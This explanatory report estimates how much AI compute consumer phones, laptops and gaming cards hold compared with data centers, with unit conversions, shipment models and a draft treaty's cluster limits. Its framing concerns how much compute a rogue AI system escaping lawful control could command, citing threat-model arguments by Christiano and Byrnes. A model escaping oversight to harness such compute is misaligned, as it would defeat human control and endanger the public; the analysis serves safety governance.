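# Forecasting how much AI computing power consumer devices will hold, and how it compares with data centers

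## What the dispersed pool is and which questions its size can answer

Consumer devices contain a large amount of computing power that can run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Recent phones and laptops have processors designed for neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, and gaming computers have graphics cards that do the same arithmetic much faster. Individuals and ordinary businesses own these machines, which are outside data centers, and no single operator controls them. Their combined capacity for AI work is the *dispersed pool*. *Compute* is the usual short word for such capacity, which engineers measure in operations per second.

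No register lists the devices in the pool, so anyone who wants to know its size has to estimate it from shipment figures, chip specifications and guesses about how long people keep their devices. The people who have tried to estimate it, or have needed an estimate, include researchers who worry about AI systems escaping human control and drafters of rules on AI hardware, and they do not all need the same figure.

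### Running a model and training one

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or *weights*, and a fairly short program that applies them. Running the finished model is called *inference*. The device loads the weights into memory, then multiplies and adds using all of them to produce each *token*, which is a word or piece of a word.

How fast a device generates text depends on how fast its chip calculates and on *memory bandwidth*, the number of bytes the chip can read from memory each second. Suppose a model has 10 billion weights of one byte each, and a laptop's neural processor can do 40 trillion operations a second while its memory delivers 100 billion bytes a second. Each token takes about 20 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the processor could calculate about 2,000 tokens a second. But the chip must also read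 all 10 billion bytes for each token, which limits the laptop to about ten tokens a second and leaves most of its advertised processing speed unused. Data centers reduce this problem by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them.

*Training*, the process that sets a model's weights, takes far more computation than inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ operations. One H100, the Nvidia data-center chip that serves as the field's standard unit of comparison, does 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, it would need about 96 years to do that training. Developers use thousands of chips at once, and those chips must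 constantly exchange results over links far faster than a home internet connection. Consumer devices therefore matter mostly for inference and for *fine-tuning*, a lighter kind of training that adjusts a finished model.

### The hardware, and the models that can run on it

A phone or thin laptop usually has a neural processing unit (NPU), a low-power part of the main chip that does the arithmetic of neural networks. Manufacturers advertise NPU speed in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, usually on 8-bit numbers. A graphics processor (GPU) is larger and uses more power. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, which takes the same sort of parallel arithmetic as running a neural network. A gaming graphics card has its own fast memory, and a model must fit in that memory to run at full speed.

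Some computers avoid that restriction with *unified memory*, one pool that the processor, the graphics unit and the NPU all share. A desktop with 100 gigabytes or more of unified memory can hold models too big for any single gaming card, though it usually reads its memory more slowly than a gaming card does.

A *data-center accelerator* is a chip built for AI work in servers, such as the H100 or Google's TPU. It has stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor and fast connections to neighboring chips. Analysts often express the capacity of other chips in *H100-equivalents* (H100e). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, says in its *Summary* of the agreement they drafted that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. An ordinary PC would therefore count as between a tenth and a third of an H100e.

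Home hardware would matter much less if only a few companies had access to the models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines an *open-weight* model as one whose parameters anyone can download, modify and fine-tune. Developers cannot take back such a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that copies survive on other sites and private disks, and that users need not install a corrected version. It also estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones, a gap that had narrowed since the previous edition of January 2025. The best open models are too large for most household machines, but gaming PCs and desktops with plenty of memory already run smaller ones.

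Nearly all of this use is lawful, and some of it is protective. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists benefits of open weights, including keeping sensitive data on the premises and letting security teams run models on their own machines when responding to an attack. Counting the whole pool as a resource for attackers would therefore be a mistake. The part that matters for safety is what a *rogue AI system*, one running outside the control of any lawful operator, could command.

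### The share argument

One argument is that the pool's size is reassuring as long as data centers hold much more compute. Lawful developers would then have most of the world's compute and could outmatch a rogue system limited to the rest.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes a mechanism that could make this true. Better chips and algorithms make training cheaper every year. More people can then afford to train a model of a given quality (the access effect), and everyone, including the richest developers, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore reach each new capability first and can keep their lead while older capabilities spread. They can use that lead for defense, for example by selling security tools that stop attacks from weaker models. Even on a task where better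 models no longer bring better results, the biggest spenders can run more copies or faster ones.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had stated a more general version of the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). It supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence over the future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous one and gain about as much. If so, a rogue system's prospects roughly follow its share of the world's resources. Its share of compute would look small, because five companies hold a large part of all accelerators.

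Pilz and colleagues themselves raise the serious objection that some capabilities may favor the attacker. They note that a very capable protein-predicting model may still not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a weaker one. They cite a review of military technologies by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which found that the balance between offense and defense varied widely as investment rose, with missiles probably favoring offense. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends many overlapping layers of defense but still concludes that the balance is uncertain, so a grave threat might remain even if developers had learned to align their own systems.

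In a comment on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai raised another difficulty. He argued that human defenders make mistakes an ideal strategist would not, and that an AI that defers to its user will go along with those mistakes. People may also fail to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, so he thought it unjustified to treat successful copying as the default. Christiano agreed that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and called this another way the assumption could fail.

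Open weights also weaken the argument. Pilz and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that each actor can use only the models it trains itself. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, people who could never have paid for the training can download the model. Large developers keep their lead at the frontier, but small actors wait for a capability only as long as open models lag behind closed ones, rather than the years it takes for training costs to fall.

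The share argument seems strongest where the two sides compete directly and continuously. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where even a slight advantage brings outsized gains. The search for software flaws looks partly similar, since attackers and defenders comb the same code. The argument is much weaker for attacks that need to succeed only once. Holding 99% of compute does little against a released pathogen unless the owners used some of it for prevention beforehand.

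### The absolute-amount argument

The opposing view is that a rogue system needs a certain amount of compute to do serious damage, however much everyone else has. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), argued for this view in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gave a 75 percent probability that, after several years of work on making the algorithm efficient, one gaming PC of January 2023 with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run, at human speed, an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann.

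Byrnes based his estimate on the brain. An earlier study by Joe Carlsmith put the number of signals crossing the brain's synapses at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second, each equivalent to perhaps 1 to 100 computer operations. Byrnes narrowed the first range to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ and chose one operation per signal. On those assumptions, 10¹⁴ operations a second is ample, which is about a tenth of what an H100 can do. He then argued that a program using the brain's learning methods directly, without simulating neurons, might need perhaps a hundred times less, though he acknowledged that he had not justified that factor. He also judged that the brain stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or some 12.5 gigabytes, which fits on the graphics card.

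Some steps in this argument are weak, and Byrnes described all his numbers as rough. The argument also depends on learning algorithms that nobody had found when he wrote. He reported that 108 forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, had arrived at a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second for an AI at human parity five years after its first appearance. This is at least 3,000 times his own figure, even though he considered the forecasters' test much easier to pass. His estimate is equivalent to a tenth of an H100, and theirs to about 300 H100s.

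Suppose, for illustration, that the pool held 10 million usable H100e. Under Byrnes's allowance, it could run about 100 million human-level systems, each on a single household machine. Under the forecasters' median, it could run about 33,000, and each would have to be split across roughly 1,000 to 3,000 PCs, which is much harder and might not work at all. The two figures differ by a factor of about 3,000, so doubling or halving the pool would matter little by comparison.

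Byrnes rejected the balance-of-power reply, which holds that if a gaming PC can run a human-level mind, a data center can run a far cleverer one, and what matters is who has the cleverer systems. He argued that large, responsible organizations may not use their advantage to protect the world from small, careless ones, because they may fail to coordinate, face attacks that are inherently hard to stop, or not try. He compared this to research that makes viruses more dangerous, which human institutions have failed to ban although many of them are powerful and full of intelligent people. He also wrote, in the earlier essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), that people might not trust a friendly AI enough to let it act in their defense.

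According to Byrnes's 2023 post, about 130,000 RTX 4090 cards had apparently been sold by then, mostly to individuals. At a third of an H100 each, the high end of MIRI's range, they add up to about 43,000 H100e, less than half of one data center in the largest class that Scher and colleagues mention (over 100,000 H100e). That is a modest share of world compute, but if Byrnes is right about what one card can run, the same cards could run 130,000 AIs as capable as John von Neumann.

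### Where one draft treaty draws the line

Rules for AI hardware have to specify how large a collection of chips can be before a government oversees it. The agreement MIRI published in November 2025 proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any set of connected chips with more than 16 H100e would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors, while smaller sets could stay where they are, unregistered.

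The figure of 16 chips rests partly on a calculation of training time. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and that they spend half their time computing. Sixteen chips would then take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A small unregistered group could thus do modest training, but a forbidden run would take too long to be practical.

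The drafters also considered ordinary owners when they set the limit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, more than all but very few individuals have, and the drafters say nobody would exceed the limit by accident with a few old gaming consoles. MIRI's *Summary* compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Another reason is enforcement. The drafters expect that a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

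In a separate post explaining its choice of training limits, MIRI's Technical Governance Team conceded that clusters of even 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also at MIRI, would nonetheless go lower. The online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s. They reason that stopping some people's interesting projects is better than setting the limit too high and getting everyone killed. Their argument works only for readers who already share their view of the danger.

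The draft's treatment of phones and laptops is less clear than its threshold suggests. Its definition of AI chips includes NPUs as well as GPUs and TPUs, and another article would track every newly made AI chip. Read literally, this might cover a great many phones, though the drafters evidently do not intend that. Their notes describe smartphone chips as easy to distinguish from AI chips, which currently have large amounts of HBM, and they leave the exact definition to an annex. The rule on clusters also covers machines that work together on one task, wherever they are, so a thousand home computers would fall under it only if they were computing jointly.

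So the limit applies to each cluster, not to the pool as a whole. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations would match today's 10²⁴ after a little more than four years. Since the draft lets anyone carry out the smaller run unobserved, the threshold would soon lose its purpose. Scher and colleagues conclude that household computers would eventually become dangerous, which is a main reason they also want to restrict research on better algorithms. They want to find existing accelerators, and not only watch new ones, because the absolute number of old chips would still be large even if they became a small fraction of the total.

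### Choosing the number to estimate

Let *D* be the compute in the dispersed pool and *A* the compute in data centers, both in H100e, and let *u* be the *usable share*, the fraction of the pool that could go to the task in question. The share argument depends on *uD* / (*A* + *D*), the usable part of the pool as a fraction of world compute. Because lawful owners keep most of their machines, this ratio is closer to a ceiling on a rogue system's share than to a forecast of it. The absolute-amount argument depends on *uD* / *q* and not on *A*, where *q* is the compute that one copy of the dangerous system needs.

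The pool's share of total computing power and its absolute size can move in opposite directions. If a pool of 20 units grows by 20 percent a year while data centers with 80 units double every year, then after three years the pool has grown by 73 percent, but its share of the total has fallen from 20 percent to about 5 percent. Someone who accepts the share argument would find this forecast reassuring and someone who accepts Byrnes's argument would not, even if they agreed on the data.

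A regulator deciding where to set a limit, or a company planning software for people's own machines, may need neither figure. A count of the devices that can run a particular model is more useful to them. That count depends heavily on memory, because ten phones with 8 GB each can't replace one desktop with 80 GB unless a program can split the model among them and still run it at an acceptable speed. Total operations per second doesn't reflect this difference. Any count of *AI-capable* devices therefore has to include the memory and processing power a device needs to qualify.

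Most of the work is the same for all of these numbers, and it goes in this order:

1. Convert the specifications of phones, laptops, desktops, graphics cards and accelerators into one unit, H100e, with a note of the number format behind each figure.
2. Count the devices of each kind that people bought each year (*annual additions*) and estimate how many are still in use (the *installed base*).
3. Correct the sales forecasts for the memory shortage of 2026, which upset many of those from before it.
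4. Measure the accelerators in data centers in the same unit, as the yardstick.
5. Project both totals to 2030.
6. Discount the nominal pool for memory, bandwidth, power, connections and the hours when owners are using their machines.

The discount comes last because it depends on the task. A phone that could answer short questions overnight may contribute nothing to running a large model, so device counts that already included the discount for one task couldn't be used for others.

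## Converting device specifications into one unit

Adding up the computing power of phones, gaming cards and data-center chips requires a common unit, and advertised figures do not provide one. A laptop maker may quote 40 TOPS (trillions of operations per second) for an NPU, while Nvidia quotes 3,352 for its top gaming card, but the two figures count different kinds of operations. Measured the same way, the card is about 21 times as fast as the NPU, rather than the 84 times that the advertised figures imply.

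### What an advertised figure counts

An operation here is one multiplication or one addition. How many operations a chip can do each second depends on *precision*, the number of bits it uses to represent each number. Using fewer bits speeds up the arithmetic and reduces memory traffic, but makes the results somewhat less accurate. According to Nvidia (2022), the H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Some newer chips also have a 4-bit mode, which doubles the rate again.

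Makers measure speed in TOPS for whole numbers (integers) and in FLOP/s for floating-point numbers, which can also represent fractions. Nvidia's H100 and recent gaming cards run 8-bit integer and 8-bit floating-point operations at the same speed, so a conversion can treat the two kinds of operation as equal.

Advertised figures may also assume *sparsity*. A weight of zero adds nothing to a result, so a chip can save time by skipping it. Nvidia's chips can do this when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, two in every group of four, and the company counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, which doubles the figure. A model runs faster this way only if someone has trimmed it to fit the pattern, which developers of open language models seldom do. A *dense* figure leaves out the skipped operations. Nvidia's product page for the H100 lists 3,958 TOPS for 8-bit numbers, and the dense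 figure is half that, 1,979.

Device specifications usually describe peak speed. Nvidia calculates its figures at the *boost clock*, a high speed that a card reaches when it is cool and has enough power. The RTX 5090, the company's top gaming card, has a boost clock of 2.41 gigahertz and a base clock of 2.01, so it loses about 17 percent of its peak speed if it gets hot and falls back to its base clock. A phone probably loses more under a long load, because it has no fan and must release all its heat through a thin case.

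Power limits affect data-center chips too. The H100 comes as a server module that draws up to 700 watts and as a card, the H100 NVL, that draws at most 400. The card's dense 8-bit rate is about 1,670 TOPS, 16 percent below the module's. The conversions that follow compare each device's peak speed with that of the 700-watt module, since makers rarely publish sustained speeds. Using peak speeds makes phones and thin laptops look more capable than they are in sustained use.

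### How a headline figure shrinks

Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page lists "3352 AI TOPS", which a longer Nvidia technical document on the design identifies as the rate for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Without sparsity, the card does 1,676 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers and 838 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit rate assumes that the chip keeps its running totals in a 16-bit format. With 32-bit totals, which lose less to rounding, the rate halves to 419 trillion.

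The 5090's headline figure falls by a factor of four when converted to dense 8-bit operations, while the H100's falls by a factor of two. The 5090 therefore has 42 percent of the H100's dense 8-bit speed, although the headline figures suggest 85 percent. Dividing the 5090's headline figure by the H100's dense rate is a worse mistake and makes one 5090 look equal to 1.7 H100s.

Comparing speeds at different number precisions also distorts comparisons between generations of gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*, which reviews the design behind the RTX 5090, traces much of the card's advertised gain to its new 4-bit mode. On 8-bit numbers, the card was only 27 percent faster than its predecessor, the RTX 4090. Nvidia demonstrated the new mode with FLUX.dev, an image-generating model that took 15 seconds to make a picture on a 4090 with 16-bit numbers and just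 over five on a 5090 with 4-bit numbers. Users do benefit from the faster results, but part of the speedup comes from shrinking the model. Nvidia says good compression methods lose almost no quality at 4 bits, though it has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the cards.

Performance figures for desktop AI machines shrink just as much when converted. Nvidia advertises its DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 128 GB of unified memory, at one petaflop, or 1,000 trillion operations a second. According to a footnote on Nvidia's specification page, this is a theoretical 4-bit rate that uses sparsity. It converts to about 250 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, an eighth of an H100's rate. Notebookcheck, a computer review site, reported that the Spark was no faster in benchmarks than an RTX 5080 or 5090, which fits the converted rates of 250 trillion for the Spark, 450 trillion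 for the 5080 and 838 trillion for the 5090.

NPU figures usually need no correction, since makers normally quote them for 8-bit numbers without sparsity. Adding up headline figures therefore overstates the computing power of some devices fourfold and of others not at all, which gives gaming cards and desktop AI machines too much weight in the total.

Numerical precision also matters for estimates of much larger stocks of chips. IFP, an American think tank, estimated how much more AI compute produced in 2026 the United States would have than China if no AI chips reached China through exports or smuggling. The estimated advantage was 21-fold when IFP rated Nvidia's newest chips by their 8-bit speed and 49-fold when it used their 4-bit speed.

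### Three ways to count an H100-equivalent

An H100e is usually defined by operations per second. *AI chip sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit rate by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7, for example, does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. A device with a dense 8-bit rate of *N* trillion operations per second counts as *N* / 1,979 H100e.

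The converted figure is only as accurate as the published specification, and specifications for the same chip can differ. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database includes the Siyuan 590, a data-center chip from the Chinese company Cambricon. One article gives its speed as 512 trillion operations per second (TOPS) on 8-bit numbers, which converts to 0.26 H100e, and Epoch AI uses that figure. Other reports give 345 TOPS on 16-bit numbers, which converts to 0.35 H100e when divided by the H100's 16-bit rate, about a third more. Published speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B also vary, from 280 to 400 TOPS on 16-bit numbers, so Epoch AI uses the whole range.

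The same division works for memory. The H100 has 80 GB, so a device with *M* gigabytes has *M* / 80 H100e by capacity. The H100 reads its memory at 3,350 GB a second, so a device that reads *B* gigabytes a second has *B* / 3,350 H100e by bandwidth. Epoch AI similarly multiplies the number of accelerators shipped by the bandwidth of each, and it now also publishes an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and the links between chips.

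Operations per second matter most when training a model, serving many users at once, or processing a long prompt, because the chip then does many calculations each time it reads the model's weights. Memory capacity determines whether a model fits on the device. Memory bandwidth limits how fast an answer appears when a device serves one person at a time, as household machines usually do.

### The speed limit for generating text

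A chip reads the weights afresh for each token, so its memory bandwidth caps its speed. Let *W* be the number of bytes it reads per token and *B* the number it can read each second. One token then takes at least *W* / *B* seconds, so

tokens per second ≤ *B* / *W*.

In a *dense model*, every token uses all the weights. ("Dense" has a different meaning in "dense operations".) If the model has *P* weights of *b* bits each, *W* is *P* × *b* / 8 bytes. A model with 70 billion weights at 4 bits has *W* = 35 GB. Mixture-of-experts models read only some of their weights for each token, so they can run faster than their total size suggests.

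An H100 reads 3,350 GB a second, so it can produce at most 3,350 / 35, or about 96, tokens a second with this model, and it has 45 GB of memory left over. The DGX Spark also has plenty of memory to spare, but it reads only 273 GB a second, so its limit is about 7.8 tokens a second. That is fast enough for someone reading the answer as it appears, but if a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the user waits about 21 minutes, compared with under two minutes on the H100.

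With a single user, both the H100 and the Spark leave more than 99 percent of their rated arithmetic capacity idle. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, two per weight, so at dense 8-bit rates the H100 could do the arithmetic for about 14,000 tokens a second and the Spark for about 1,800. In a data center that serves many people together, an H100 could in principle produce 96 tokens a second for each of nearly 150 users before arithmetic became the constraint. A computer at home usually has one user, so its spare capacity goes unused.

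A model slightly too big for a graphics card's memory can run much more slowly, as the RTX 5090 shows. The card reads 1,792 GB a second, which would allow 51 tokens a second if the model fit, but it has 32 GB of memory and the model needs 35. The remaining 3 GB must stay in the computer's main memory and be sent to the card for every token. The connection between them, fifth-generation PCIe, carries at most 64 GB a second in each direction. Reading 32 GB on the card takes about 18 milliseconds and fetching the other 3 GB takes about 47, so the limit drops to 15 tokens a second. The screen and the model's working data also take up memory on the card. If they push another 3 GB of the model off it, the limit falls to about 9, hardly better than the Spark's. The owner could instead compress the model to 3 bits per weight, or about 26 GB, but a model compressed that far usually gives worse answers.

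Real speeds are usually lower than these limits. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, points out that inference also reads and writes the *KV cache*, the data the model has stored about the text so far, which grows large in long conversations. *Speculative decoding* can produce tokens faster than the formula predicts. A small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one reading of its weights, so good guesses yield several tokens per reading. The formula still gives the maximum number of readings per second, so it remains a sound way to compare devices.

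### Conversion table

The table puts seven devices on the same scale. The RTX 5060 represents mid-range gaming cards. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5060 Family* page lists it at 614 AI TOPS with 8 GB of memory, and TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5060* (2025) gives its bandwidth. Because the 5060 belongs to the same generation as the 5090, its headline TOPS figure also needs dividing by four. The phone and laptop rows use round numbers to represent their class. The Mac is Apple's Mac Studio desktop with the M3 Ultra chip and the most memory Apple offered at its launch in 2025.

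| Device | Advertised TOPS | Dense 8-bit TOPS | H100e by operations | Memory in GB (H100e) | Bandwidth in GB/s (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3,958 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 80 (1.00) | 3,350 (1.00) |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 838 | 0.42 | 32 (0.40) | 1,792 (0.53) |
| RTX 5060 | 614 | about 154 | 0.08 | 8 (0.10) | 448 (0.13) |
| DGX Spark | 1,000 | about 250 | 0.13 | 128 (1.60) | 273 (0.08) |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | none | none | unknown | 512 (6.40) | 819 (0.24) |
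| Laptop with a 40-TOPS NPU | 40 | 40 | 0.02 | 16 (0.20) | 100 (0.03) |
| Phone with a 35-TOPS NPU | 35 | 35 | 0.02 | 8 (0.10) | 60 (0.02) |

The Mac has no figure for operations because Apple does not publish one for its graphics unit, which does most of the computation when a Mac runs a large model. The Mac's memory easily holds the 70-billion-weight model, and its bandwidth limits it to about 23 tokens a second, three times the Spark's limit.

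The laptop row is a quick check on larger estimates. Dividing 40 by 1,979 gives about 0.02 H100e, so about 50 of these laptops match one H100 in operations per second. An estimate of 100 laptops probably comes from comparing the laptop's dense figure with the H100's sparse one. It takes about 34 laptops to match an H100's bandwidth and five to match its memory.

MIRI's statement that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware seems to overstate the capacity of consumer machines. It fits PCs with good gaming cards fairly well, since an RTX 4090 has a third of the capacity of an H100 and an RTX 5060 Ti, advertised at 759 TOPS, has about a tenth. But a laptop that relies on its NPU has only a fifth of the lowest consumer capacity that MIRI's range implies. Many laptops also have a graphics unit that can run models, so their total capacity is higher than the NPU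 figure.

Most of the consumer devices in the table rate higher in H100e by memory bandwidth than by operations. The RTX 5060 rises from 0.08 H100e by operations to 0.13 by bandwidth, because gaming cards have fast memory relative to their arithmetic speed. The Spark is the exception and falls from 0.13 to 0.08. Counting only operations therefore understates how well a gaming card serves one person and overstates how well the Spark does.

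### Where to draw the cutoff

A total also depends on which devices it leaves out. Two influential estimates of the world's AI compute exclude almost everything in consumers' hands.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the computing power supplement to the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* about rapid AI progress, counts a chip only if it meets two conditions. Its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is its dense operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number, must be at least 4,000. Its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, must be at least 4. The H100 has a TPP of about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800, and a performance density of 19.4. Dean sums up the rule as anything "at least ¼ as efficient as the H100".

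At 8 bits, the TPP threshold of 4,000 equals 500 dense TOPS, or about 0.25 H100e. The RTX 5090 qualifies, with a TPP of 6,704 and a density of 8.9, as does the RTX 4090, with 5,285 and 8.7. The RTX 5080 has a higher density than either, 9.5, but it does not qualify because its chip is half the size of the 5090's and its TPP is only 3,602. The Spark, the 5060 and every laptop and phone in the table fall far below the TPP threshold.

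In practice, Dean's forecast leaves out even the 4090 and 5090, because it estimates production from the supply of HBM and the advanced packaging that joins it to a processor. Gaming cards use ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM. Dean calls TPP a strong proxy for inference but uses memory bandwidth to calculate inference capacity. The proxy works better for data-center chips than for consumer machines, because the ratio of bandwidth to operations varies more among consumer machines.

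Epoch AI leaves gaming cards and other consumer chips out of its database, reasoning that close to 90 percent of Nvidia's recent revenue has come from data centers and that AI chips already make up a sizable share of all chip sales. In 2025, Nvidia's data-center business alone had sales of about $200 billion, compared with $800 billion for all semiconductors. Epoch AI concludes that consumer devices are collectively not very significant, though some are useful for small-scale AI work.

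Revenue is a poor guide to how computing power is divided between consumer devices and data centers, because consumer hardware is much cheaper per operation. The RTX 5060 went on sale at $299, or about $3,900 per H100e. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia earned about $25,000 on average for each H100 or H200. Newer accelerators narrow the gap. Epoch AI puts the B200 at $33,000 to $42,000, and Dean rates it at 2.5 times the H100's speed, which works out to $13,000 to $17,000 per H100e. A dollar spent on the gaming card still buys more than three times as many operations. Gaming cards could therefore account for a much larger share of the world's operations than of its chip revenue, but finding that share requires counting the cards.

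Both rules make sense for their purpose. Developers train large models on big clusters of fast chips, and a million phones would be useless to them. Someone estimating the computing power spread across consumer devices needs a memory cutoff, which depends on the model. A model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits takes up 4 GB and fits on a good phone, while the 70-billion-weight model needs 35 GB, too much for any single gaming card in the table.

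### What each choice does to the total

An invented pool shows how much these decisions matter. Suppose it contains 1,000 of the laptops in the table, 100 RTX 5060 cards, 10 RTX 5090 cards and 10 DGX Sparks. The same 1,120 devices give very different totals under different rules:

| Counting rule | Total in H100e |
|---|---|
| Dense 8-bit operations, all devices | 33 |
| Dense 4-bit operations where the chip has a 4-bit mode | 47 |
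| Advertised figures divided by the H100's dense 8-bit rate | 73 |
| Memory bandwidth | 49 |
| Memory capacity | 230 |
| Dense 8-bit operations, only devices that pass Dean's rule | 4.2 |
| Dense 8-bit operations, only devices with at least 35 GB of memory | 1.3 |
| Data-center chips only, as Epoch AI counts | 0 |

Using advertised figures more than doubles the total, and all of the increase comes from the gaming cards and the Sparks. The 4-bit row rises for a different reason. Nvidia's newest consumer chips run faster on 4-bit numbers, but the H100 has no 4-bit mode and handles them at its 8-bit speed. (The row assumes that the laptops' NPUs gain nothing either.)

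Memory capacity gives by far the largest total, 230 H100e, because the laptops contribute 200. But their memory is spread across a thousand separate machines, so this total is a poor guide to which models the pool could run. Memory is more useful as a filter. Only the ten Sparks have the 35 GB needed to hold the 70-billion-weight model, so requiring that much memory cuts the total by operations from 33 H100e to 1.3.

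Dense 8-bit operations are the best common unit for comparing consumer devices with data centers, because Epoch AI's totals for accelerators already use them. Each count of consumer devices should state the minimum memory a device needs to be included, and any claim about how fast those devices generate text must also account for their memory bandwidth.

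## Counting phones and laptops with neural processors

Market research firms publish figures on phone and PC shipments, and several also estimate what share of these devices has AI hardware. Multiplying shipments by that share gives the number of AI-capable devices added each year.

### From shipments to devices in use

Let *S*(*t*) be the number of devices shipped in year *t*, *h*(*t*) the share of them that is AI-capable, and *N*(*t*) the number of AI-capable devices in use at the end of the year. Then

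*N*(*t*) = *S*(*t*) × *h*(*t*) + *r*(*t*) × *N*(*t* − 1),

where *r*(*t*) is the fraction of last year's devices that people still use a year later. That fraction depends on the devices' ages, because few people discard a one-year-old laptop and many discard a six-year-old one. A *survival curve* gives the percentage of devices still in use a certain number of years after their sale. The three curves here are assumptions, with average lives of four, five and six years:

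| Average life | 1 year | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 95% | 85% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Five years | 98% | 95% | 85% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Six years | 99% | 97% | 93% | 85% | 72% | 50% | 30% | 15% |

PCs in 2025 illustrate the method. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, put worldwide shipments that year at 270.2 million, and in October 2025 Gartner (2025) estimated that 31 percent would have an NPU. That makes 83.8 million new AI PCs. Gartner also estimated that manufacturers shipped 21.5 million AI PCs in 2023 and 38.1 million in 2024. On the five-year curve, 95 percent of the 2023 machines and 98 percent of the 2024 machines were still in use at the end of 2025, a total of 57.8 million. Adding the 2025 shipments gives an installed base of about 142 million.

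The four-year curve gives 138 million, and the six-year curve adds less than a million to the central figure. Lifetimes matter little so far because owners had bought more than half of these PCs within the year. They will matter much more by 2030. In a market with steady sales, the installed base equals annual sales times average life, so a six-year life gives a base 50% larger than a four-year life.

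Gartner counts devices shipped to distributors and shops, and some of those devices sit unsold for months. The calculation also leaves out the Macs that Apple sold between late 2020 and 2022, which have NPUs. Those NPUs were slow, so including them would add more to the device count than to the compute.

### What counts as an AI PC

The 31 percent figure depends on a broad definition. Gartner (2024) counts every PC with an embedded NPU, however slow, including Macs with Apple's own processors. Microsoft's label for Windows machines that can run its on-device AI features, *Copilot+ PC*, is stricter and requires an NPU that reaches at least 40 TOPS. In early 2024, IDC, a competitor of Gartner, divided AI PCs into those with NPUs below 40 TOPS, between 40 and 60, and above 60.

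Counterpoint Research also sorts laptops into three classes, whose names are easy to misread. An "AI-basic" laptop has an NPU for entry-level tasks, an "AI-advanced" one is fast enough for demanding generative work, and an "AI-capable" one, the most powerful, relies on a high-end graphics processor. Counterpoint estimated that AI-advanced machines made up about 39 percent of PC shipments in 2025.

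Counterpoint's 39 percent is higher than Gartner's 31, even though its stricter definition should give a smaller share. One likely reason is that Counterpoint counts speed from a graphics processor as well as from an NPU. Another is that its classes describe laptops, which have NPUs more often than desktops do. Gartner (2025) put the AI share of 2025 laptops at 35.7 percent and that of desktops at 16.4 percent.

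Macs account for much of the difference between Gartner's count and Microsoft's. Apple shipped 24.8 million computers in 2025, all with NPUs. Subtracting them from Gartner's 83.8 million AI PCs leaves 59 million, or 22 percent of all PCs. The Copilot+ share must be lower, since many of those Windows machines have NPUs well below 40 TOPS. In 2024 Macs made up about three-fifths of all AI PCs, so much of the early growth Gartner recorded came from ordinary Mac sales.

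| Definition | Share of 2025 PC shipments | Millions of PCs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint, AI-advanced | about 39% | 105 |
| Gartner, any NPU | 31% | 84 |
| Any NPU, Windows machines only | 22% | 59 |
| Microsoft, Copilot+ | under 22% | under 59 |

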